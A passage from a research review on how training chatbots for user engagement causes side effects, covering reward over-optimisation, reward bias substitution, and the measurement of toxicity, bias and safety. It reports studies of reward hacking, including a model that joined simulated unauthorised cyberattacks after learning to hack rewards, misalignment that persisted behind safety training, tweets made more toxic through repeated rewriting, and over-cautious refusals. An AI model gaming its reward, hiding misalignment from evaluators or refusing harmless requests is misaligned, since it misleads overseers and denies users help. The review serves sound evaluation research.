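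PPO can also build on its own changes. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so a slightly hostile policy can generate more hostile replies for the next round to reinforce. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a given improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how far the two methods have optimised. When they compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the results looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak in quality.

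Lamparth and colleagues describe a more systematic comparison of the two methods by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and checked how well the models' accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, both methods made the unwanted trait more common, but by different amounts. It became about three times as common under best-of-16 and appeared in nearly every response after PPO. A side effect under best-of-N is therefore a good reason to expect one under PPO.

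### Side effects, reward hacking, over-optimisation and broad generalisation

Researchers use several overlapping terms for the problems that can arise when a model is trained on a reward. The table lists a way to detect each problem.

| Term | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Training changes a behaviour that the reward was not meant to target | Measure the behaviour before and after training |
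| Reward hacking | The score rises through a feature that the reward model overvalues | Ask people to judge the highest-scoring responses |
| Over-optimisation | Further training raises the score but lowers true quality | Track an independent measure of quality throughout training |
| Broad generalisation | A habit learned in a narrow setting changes behaviour in unrelated ones | Test the model on tasks unlike those in training |

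Training can have side effects even when the reward model accurately predicts what users like. If users of a comedy app enjoy being insulted, a chatbot trained on their reactions will become ruder, which is a side effect if the developer wanted only funnier jokes.

Gao and colleagues published the standard study of over-optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. As they optimised a chatbot against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

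R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The team fitted it to data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy explain part of this pattern. If the error is independent of true quality and both follow bell curves, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate the score. The real share of any gain in the score equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, so half the gain is real when the two variances are equal. This explains why quality improves less than the score but not why it declines, so Gao and colleagues concluded that other kinds of error must also contribute.

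In their PPO experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to DPO and similar methods and found a similar rise and fall. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

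*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much optimisation can gain from a given amount of data. The limit is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds little and risks doing harm. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log M by only 40%. The paper's measurements fit this pattern closely for both best-of-N and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, but they don't include any policies trained with PPO.

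Stopping training before quality starts to fall does not prevent side effects, because a trait that covaries with the reward begins to change with the first update, when quality may still be improving. In the worked example, hostility has already more than doubled at β = 0.1, though users need not be less satisfied at that point.

The covariance formula describes each prompt's responses separately, so it leaves out broad generalisation, in which a network trained to cheat on one kind of task may also change how it behaves on tasks where nobody calculated a reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model's scores on tests of misalignment rose when it began to hack its reward, but not in training runs where it never learned to hack. When prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored close to models that didn't. What a model learns seems to depend on both the hack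 and how the training presents it.

*training a misaligned reward seeker*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a model that took part in unauthorised cyberattacks in every simulated incident after it was trained to hack rewards. It never did so before that training. Ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong. Safety training can also hide the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which safety training appeared to work on prompts like those used in the training, but misalignment persisted when the model acted as an agent.

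The models in these experiments learned to cheat, and none were rewarded for engagement. The results make it plausible that a chatbot rewarded for manipulating users in one setting would become less trustworthy in others, but they do not show how likely this is.

### Penalising one feature can shift the problem to another

One remedy for a side effect is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the unwanted trait appears. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops a trait from becoming more common, which is β log(m₁/m₀) in the notation above. In the worked example, this is exactly 0.1, the size of the original gap. The result assumes a detector can reliably recognise the trait, and the team did not train a model with the penalty.

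A penalty also changes the covariance of the reward with every other trait. If L is a response's length and the developer subtracts λL from the reward, then another trait g changes at a rate of

Cov(g, r − λL) = Cov(g, r) − λ · Cov(g, L).

Confident answers are often shorter because they leave out caveats. When they are, Cov(g, L) is negative and a penalty on length also rewards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem "reward bias substitution", in which developers remove the reward for one biased feature and the model learns to exploit a related one instead.

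The demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, trained with GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO. The reward was an open reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the response. There were four training runs at each of three values of λ, each lasting 600 steps with β = 0.02. The trained chatbots were then tested on the length, accuracy and stated confidence of their responses.

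| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but at λ = 8 the chatbot got many more trivia questions wrong while reporting slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less useful for predicting whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The size of the damage is uncertain because there were only four runs per setting, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. A measure of sycophancy showed no clear change.

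The evidence that confidence replaced length as a way to earn reward is less convincing. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 of them because accuracy fell. A chatbot trained to be brief might skip reasoning that helps it recall facts. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the trained chatbot relied more on sounding confident.

Other findings make substitution plausible as a general problem. The team analysed 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy in such conversations. The team also cites work by Miao and colleagues in which PPO with a length penalty ended in over-cautious refusals, although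 Miao and colleagues did not measure how often these refusals occurred without the penalty.

Standard checks on a reward model can miss all of this. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Over a whole set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N chooses between responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, the correction lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. Another published method weakened the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the chosen responses for four.

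The team also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, because the difference depends on what the chatbot does after training. None of the 30 published studies of corrections they surveyed reported enough information to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising a chatbot against the corrected reward, with best-of-N or a short training run, and then measuring features that the correction did not target. For example, a developer who penalises toxicity in an engagement reward should check whether the chatbot has replaced insults with polite contempt that a toxicity classifier does not detect.

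## How toxicity, bias and safety behaviour are measured

Researchers test whether training changed a chatbot's behaviour by giving the same prompts to the versions from before and after training and scoring both sets of responses. The choice of score matters because toxicity, bias and safety each cover several behaviours, which can change in opposite directions. Toxic language includes swearing, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. A biased chatbot may endorse a stereotype, apply it to a particular person or give worse answers to users from some groups. A safe chatbot should refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and avoid deceiving people or encouraging them to do something dangerous.

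### Toxicity scores

Researchers usually score toxicity with the Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for attributes such as threats, insults, profanity and identity attacks. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

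That definition is awkward for research on engagement because it assumes that toxic comments drive people away. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and cites evidence against this assumption. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The review also notes that Jigsaw's annotators could label a comment toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, although the definition requires both. This mismatch is a flaw in the tool, but it helps research on engagement because the classifier can still recognise rudeness that keeps people talking.

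Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known set of test prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked on Reddit. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each sentence in half. A model continues the first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation.

Suppose a test has n prompts with k responses to each, and T(yᵢⱼ) is the toxicity score of response j to prompt i. Two common summaries are

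average toxicity = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ T(yᵢⱼ), and

expected maximum toxicity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ T(yᵢⱼ).

The second measure averages the toxicity score of the most toxic response to each prompt. Gehman and colleagues also report a toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one response scoring 0.5 or more. The table shows made-up scores for five responses to one prompt.

| Version | Toxicity scores | Average | Maximum | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
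|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Yes |
| After training | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |

Average toxicity rises by half while maximum toxicity falls by half, so the typical response has become ruder but the occasional very toxic one has gone. Training against a reward often makes a chatbot's responses less varied, which can lower the maximum without making the typical response any politer. A study should therefore report both the average and the maximum.

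The worst-case measures also rise with the number of responses drawn per prompt. If 2% of a chatbot's responses are toxic, whatever the prompt, the chance of getting at least one toxic response is 9.6% in five tries and 39.7% in 25. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 responses per prompt, while Li and colleagues drew five and sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely words rarer. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly.

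Prompting a model with half a sentence from a web page is also a poor substitute for testing it in conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation does not mention. This hardly matters for continuations of 20 tokens, but an insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's response would not affect the score. A chatbot that learned to open with a long, friendly preamble would therefore get a lower toxicity score, whatever came afterwards.

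### Where toxicity classifiers go wrong

Gehman and colleagues read a toxicity score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw scaled the scores on data that was half toxic, unlike almost any real collection of text. People also disagree about what is toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Only half of the participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90% likely to be toxic. A rise in average toxicity from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore does not directly show how many more people would take offence.

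Classifiers also make systematic errors about particular groups. An early version of Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man" because the sentence named an identity, and several studies found that Perspective over-flags African-American English. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five missed hate expressed in coded language without slurs. They also wrongly flagged people arguing against hate or using a reclaimed slur about themselves.

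These errors can distort a comparison between two versions of a chatbot, because an engagement reward can change what the chatbot talks about and how informally it writes. If a companion chatbot starts to mirror its users' African-American English, its toxicity score may rise even though it has become no ruder. The score may also fall if polite contempt replaces insults. The best check is to have people rate a sample of responses from both versions. When Gehman and colleagues did a small check of this kind, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of texts written by GPT-2.

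Another problem is that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used collection of tests. If a researcher compares a chatbot's score this year with one published two years ago, the difference may come entirely from changes to the classifier.

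Perspective is still running but will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which record how the tool behaved but cannot provide scores for new responses. Anyone who wants to compare a 2027 chatbot with an older one will have to score the responses of both with another method.

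None of the replacements is ideal. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and reflects its definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that apply a definition of harm written in the prompt, so two teams using the same model may measure different things. Open models still have a clear advantage for before-and-after studies, because researchers can save the exact version and publish the prompt.

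The classifier used for testing should also be independent of the training. If developers use the same classifier to penalise toxicity and to test for it, the chatbot may only have learned to avoid what that classifier detects. Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity throughout the field, with researchers using Perspective to filter the training text, supply the labels and evaluate the resulting models.

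### Four ways to measure demographic bias

The most direct method is to ask the chatbot whether it agrees with a stereotype. Li and colleagues used 1,152 statements, one for each combination of 24 demographic groups, 16 topics and three wordings. The stereotype agreement score is the fraction of statements to which the chatbot answers "yes".

This prejudice score is easy to understand, but it also rises if a chatbot becomes more agreeable in general. A second test in the same study describes 983 immoral actions and asks whether each is against human morality, so "yes" is always the right answer. A chatbot that said yes more often would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced, and the scores did move in those directions after training. Adding innocent actions to the second test, and flattering or neutral statements about the same groups to the first, would help to separate agreeableness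 from prejudice.

Likelihood-based scores avoid asking the model for an opinion. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One pair describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its twin has "male" instead. Each sentence S receives the score

score(S) = Σᵢ log P( uᵢ | the rest of S ),

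where the sum runs over the words uᵢ that both sentences share. Leaving out the words that differ stops a sentence from winning just because it contains a more common name. The model's result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%.

The CrowS-Pairs scoring method suits models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. A chatbot predicts each word only from the words before it, and Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to calculate the same score for such models. Researchers who apply CrowS-Pairs to chatbots therefore need a substitute, such as the probability of the whole sentence. That probability depends partly on how common the names in the sentence are, a problem the original score was designed to avoid.

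The sentences are also unreliable. One pair contrasts people from "the Middle East" with people from "the Canada", so a model could prefer the stereotyped version because it is better English. Another contrasts mentally ill people with white people, so it does not test attitudes to disability alone. The dataset's GitHub page, *CrowS-Pairs*, now carries a warning that the dataset "may not be a good indicator" of social bias because of serious problems that Blodgett and colleagues found in 2021.

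Researchers can also misread the sign of a score. *KARMA* reports CrowS-Pairs results on a scale that includes negative numbers and treats lower as better, so it counts one small model's fall from −0.192 to −2.070 as an improvement. If the score is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in each pair, zero means no preference. At −2.070, the model would typically assign the counter-stereotyped sentence about eight times the probability of the stereotyped one, which is a strong preference in the other direction. A score this low may also mean that training made the model worse at modelling ordinary sentences.

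The third approach tests whether a model applies stereotypes to individuals. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote templates for 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". "Unknown" is correct unless the story goes on to say which of them is struggling. A companion question asks who is good at mathematics, to check that the model does not just name girls more often. The bias score is

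s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1.

For ambiguous stories, Parrish and colleagues multiply this score by 1 minus the model's accuracy, because a stereotype does more harm the more often it appears. The score runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. *PakBBQ* (2025), a Pakistani adaptation, notes that a larger absolute value means a greater influence of bias, whatever the sign. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score of zero shows only that a model has no consistent bias across about 25 templates per category, all of which test American stereotypes. It does not establish that the model is fair.

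Bias scores can also change when the same test is repeated. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) asked 10,576 questions in Filipino repeatedly with different random seeds. The scores varied considerably, so they reported averages. They note that earlier studies put each question to a model only once.

The last approach measures how a chatbot treats its own users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, tests whether ChatGPT's responses differ with the user's name. It argues that fairness to the user deserves as much attention as fairness to the people a chatbot describes, because people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. The study focuses mainly on differences in response quality and differences that reinforce harmful stereotypes.

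Dialect can reveal a user's background even when a prompt contains no name. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that training on human feedback weakened the stereotypes models expressed when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but not the stereotypes triggered by African-American English alone.

### A chatbot that looks both fair and biased

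The same chatbot can appear unbiased on one measure and biased on another. Suppose that a chatbot always says no when asked whether girls are bad at mathematics. When asked who is bad at mathematics in the ambiguous BBQ story, it assigns a probability of 60% to "unknown", 30% to the girl and 10% to the boy. When asked who is good at mathematics, it assigns 60% to "unknown", 10% to the girl and 30% to the boy.

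Now suppose users dislike noncommittal answers, and training on their reactions cuts the probability of "unknown" to 20%. The probabilities of the other two answers rise in proportion, to 60% and 20%.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype agreement | 0% | 0% |
| BBQ score, taking the most probable answer | 0 | 1 |
| BBQ score, drawing answers at random | 0.2 | 0.4 |
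| Probability of the stereotyped answer divided by that of its opposite | 3 | 3 |

Before training, the chatbot is perfectly fair on the first two measures and biased on the others. Training moves one of the BBQ scores from the ideal value to the worst possible one but leaves the first and last measures unchanged. The chatbot's preference for the stereotype over its opposite does not change, but it now guesses instead of answering "unknown".

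Tests of real models show similar disagreements. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes work by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests, including BBQ, but significant bias on tests of implicit associations. Larger models tended to show more implicit bias.

### Safety behaviour

Compliance with harmful requests is the share of harmful prompts for which the chatbot provides the requested help. Wrongful refusal is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. The harmless prompts should include some that sound dangerous, because almost any chatbot will answer the obviously harmless ones.

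A single refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts combined hides whether compliance with harmful requests has changed. Suppose training doubles that compliance from 5% to 10%, which may make the chatbot unfit for release, and cuts wrongful refusals from 20% to 8%. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the overall refusal rate falls from 57.5% to 49%. It would also fall to 49% if compliance stayed at 5% and wrongful refusals dropped to 3%, which would be a clear improvement.

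Measuring compliance also requires somebody to judge the content of the response. A chatbot may apologise and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, or agree to help and then write something useless. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will get both cases wrong.

Average refusal rates can conceal differences between users. Haq and Saldías gave two open models the same writing tasks about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses. In some prompts the user stated their identity, and in others the instruction was in African-American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. The models refused more often when the user said they were Black, but almost never when the instruction was in dialect. The responses to dialect were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. However, each dialect appeared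 in only one form of instruction, so casual wording such as "Yo" and "a quick lil' one-sentence response" may explain part of the effect.

Some safety tests are easy to score automatically, such as one in which Li and colleagues told a chatbot private information, asked it to keep the secret and then asked for it back. Deception and harmful encouragement are harder to score because they depend on context. "You should trust yourself" is good advice for a nervous job applicant but terrible for someone who has decided to stop taking insulin. A judge therefore has to read the conversation and apply a written standard. The measured rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the scenarios. If every simulated user is in crisis, a 10% rate of harmful encouragement is a poor guide to how often the chatbot would encourage harm in ordinary use, though a rise from 10% to 20% on the same scenarios would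 still be worrying.

### Model judges

The judge is often another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Its errors can distort a comparison even if they are fairly rare. If p is the true rate of harmful responses, s is the share of them that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then

observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful responses doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed rate rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%, because most of the responses the judge flags are harmless. If training instead makes the chatbot's style more emotional, and the judge then wrongly flags 7% of harmless responses, the observed rate rises to about 7.7% even if the true rate is still 1%. To correct for these errors, researchers need people to check samples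 of the chatbot's responses from before and after training, including responses that the judge did not flag.

The format of the question can also change a model's judgement. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as rudeness, intelligence and aggression, on a scale from 1 to 5. The tweets in each pair said the same thing, one in African-American English and the other in standard American English. The models rated the African-American versions more negatively, and the gap was larger when they saw both tweets together than when they rated each alone, though not consistently across versions of Llama. Side-by-side comparison is a common way to test a new chatbot against an old one, so if the new one writes more informally, a model judge may exaggerate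 how rude it has become.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity publish its settings and system prompt. Choosing a judge unrelated to the reward model also makes sense, because the two are then less likely to miss the same problems.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Both versions of the chatbot should receive the same prompts, with the same system prompt, temperature and number of responses per prompt. The same version of the classifier or judge should score all the responses. These requirements rule out comparing a new result with an old one from somebody else's paper.

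Researchers should test the chatbot after every stage of training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, SFT caused most of the rise in stereotype agreement. Had they tested only the pretrained model and the final one, they could easily have attributed the rise to PPO.

Studies also need several sampling seeds and several training seeds. Repeating the test with different sampling seeds, as Gamboa and colleagues did, shows how much one trained chatbot's answers vary. But even a thousand responses from one PPO run can't show whether a second run would have the same side effect. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the training with different seeds, which takes far more computation.

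A control shows what training would have done without the engagement signal. The researchers train a second copy of the starting model on the same prompts, for the same number of steps and with the same KL penalty, but with a reward unrelated to engagement, such as a reward model fitted to the same conversations with shuffled labels. The control should end up about as far from the starting model as the engagement-trained version, since a model that has barely changed can't show the effects of change in general. If toxic responses rise from 2% to 5% with the engagement reward and from 2% to 4% with the control, only one of the three percentage points is due to engagement. *KARMA* compares two PPO-trained versions of each model with the untrained original, so its results cannot separate the effect of the Reddit reward from the effect of PPO itself.

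Studies should report changes in both absolute and relative terms, because similar relative increases can reflect very different absolute changes. A rise in toxic responses from 1% to 2% is a 100% increase, but only ten more toxic responses per thousand. Li and colleagues report a 150% increase in stereotypical bias, with the score rising from below 0.4 to above 0.8. This means a typical model agreed with more than 460 additional statements out of 1,152.

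Detecting small absolute changes also requires large tests. If a chatbot gives 10 toxic responses to 1,000 prompts before training and 20 afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, treating the responses as independent, so the apparent doubling is compatible with no change. With 5,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would be roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points.

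## Toxicity and hostility under different engagement signals

An engagement reward can make a chatbot more or less hostile, depending on which signal it predicts. The clearest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who applied several signals to BlenderBot and counted the unfriendly responses under each. BlenderBot is a chatbot with about 3 billion parameters that Meta had put online for the public. Their data contained 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users, recorded between August 2022 and January 2023.

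### Rewarding replies, long messages and joy

For each signal, the team trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user's next message would show that signal. They then used the classifier to select from 20 candidate responses generated by BlenderBot (best-of-N). As a control, they kept the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

Crowdworkers compared each selected response with an ordinary BlenderBot response to the same conversation. Their instructions defined a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", and the majority of five votes decided each comparison. GPT-3.5 then labelled 200 responses per signal for five kinds of behaviour. The table shows each signal's lead in the crowdworker comparisons (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) and how often each behaviour occurred.

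| What the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Seeks information | Off-topic | Insincere | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Nothing (most probable candidate) | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
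| A reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding any reply at all raised controversial responses from 17.0% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9.0% to 12.5%. Rewarding joyful replies cut these rates to 8.5% and 6.0%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a controversial or confrontational message can provoke the user into writing again. The three signals based on a five-word reply and the user's mood support this. Unfriendliness was almost unchanged when the reward required only five words, but it fell when the reward also depended on the mood of the reply, because an angry reply no longer counted as a success.

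Crowdworkers liked the reward for long replies best. It won 43% of comparisons and lost 31%, but it also tied for the most unfriendly responses. A company that tested only which chatbot people preferred would have chosen this reward without noticing the unfriendliness. Crowdworkers did seem to dislike the bad responses, but the others were good enough for the reward to win overall. Its lead grew from 12 percentage points to about 16 when the team left out selected responses that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere.

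### How far to trust the BlenderBot results

With 200 responses per signal, the rise in unfriendliness under the reply reward amounts to seven extra responses. Assuming independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is −2.6 to 9.6 percentage points, and the interval for the rise in controversial responses is −0.4 to 15.4 points. Both intervals include zero, so the rates may not have changed from those of ordinary BlenderBot.

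The difference between signals is much clearer. The share of controversial responses was 16 percentage points higher with the reply reward than with the joy reward (interval about 9 to 23), and the share of unfriendly responses was 6.5 points higher (interval about 1 to 12). The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of signal affects these behaviours, but weaker evidence that rewarding replies makes a chatbot more hostile than it was before. Pang and colleagues published no significance tests for these behaviours.

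GPT-3.5's labels agreed with the researchers' own more than 90% of the time, but even a 5% error rate would be large compared with a change of 3.5 points. "Controversial" also doesn't mean the same thing as toxic. As Pang and colleagues point out, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations, such as one about an injustice. The team collected 100 crowdworker comparisons for every signal and then another 100 only for the signals that were doing well, which tends to exaggerate those signals' leads.

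The classifier for replies was right 68% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, and it seems to have ranked hostile responses only slightly higher than others. If 9% of BlenderBot's candidates were unfriendly in every conversation and the classifier had always ranked those first, best-of-20 would have chosen an unfriendly response about 85% of the time, rather than the actual 12.5%.

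Nobody has repeated the comparison with PPO, which could produce larger or smaller changes. The reply classifier gave ordinary BlenderBot responses an average score of 0.957 and the selected ones 0.999. Best-of-N selected the highest-scoring response however small the difference, but under PPO the size of the difference would matter. If the reward were the predicted probability and β were 0.1, a gain of 0.042 would make a response only about 1.5 times as likely relative to an ordinary one. Using the log-odds of a reply as the reward would stretch these differences and could produce a much larger effect. BlenderBot is also far less capable than the chatbots of 2026, which have more ways to keep a conversation going, both pleasant and unpleasant.

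### Does provocation earn replies?

Research on social media suggests that provocation is one of several ways to hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, randomly hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and those users spent less time there. But people scrolling through a feed often see someone else being insulted, whereas a hostile chatbot insults the user whose reply it is trained to get. *No Love Among Haters* (2023), which is closer to the chatbot case, found no significant link in ordinary Reddit forums between how toxic the replies to a person's first post were and whether that person stayed active. Results in hateful forums were mixed. On the Facebook page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, toxic comments drew an average of 0.13 replies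 and other comments 0.71, according to *Measuring the Outreach Efforts of Public Health Authorities and the Public Response*. Questions may be a better way to get replies. Soufan (2026), in *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X*, studied 2,258 posts and found that those expressing doubt or asking something got about 13% more replies, after controlling for topic, length and links. BlenderBot fits this pattern, since the reply reward increased information-seeking by 15 points and unfriendliness by only 3.5. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, studied Japanese posts on X and found much more anger in the replies to posts that seemed intended to enrage people, which helps to explain why a reward for joyful replies worked against hostility.

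### Rewriting posts to gain engagement

Optimising for engagement can make a model's output more toxic even without further training. In 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 write a tweet and revise it repeatedly to make it more engaging. The tweets became more toxic over successive rounds. They called this in-context reward hacking, because the model's behaviour changes in response to the text in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

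Repeated rewriting can produce more hostile text than best-of-N, which only chooses among first drafts. Each round starts from the previous draft, so a sarcastic second draft can lead to a contemptuous fifth one that the model would almost never have written as a first draft.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B. They scored every draft with the Perspective API and checked whether toxicity tended to rise over the rounds. Their measure uses Kendall's rank correlation,

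κ = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 ),

where n is the number of drafts, C is the number of pairs in which the later draft is more toxic, and D is the number in which it is less toxic. The toxicity growth rate is the share of runs in which κ is above zero. If toxicity moved at random, this would be about 50%.

They also tried three safeguards. In the first, the model checked each draft for harmful content and rewrote it if necessary. In the second, they prompted the model to put safety ahead of the task. The third was their own method, LLM-based constraint optimisation (LCO), in which the model lists possible harms and rules for avoiding them before starting the task.

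| Model | No safeguard | Self-check | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 58.8% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

Without a safeguard, toxicity rose in most runs with every model, although for GPT-3.5 the share of runs was only a little above chance. LCO brought that share close to 50% or below for all four models. It fell most for GPT-4, by 39 percentage points, or about half its original rate. The much simpler safety-first prompt worked better than LCO on GPT-3.5 and Qwen but helped far less on GPT-4 and Llama.

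The growth rate records the direction of the change but not its size, so a run in which toxicity rises from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as one in which it rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Some of the samples are also small. The published test statistics are consistent with about 50 runs for GPT-4 and about 20 for Llama.

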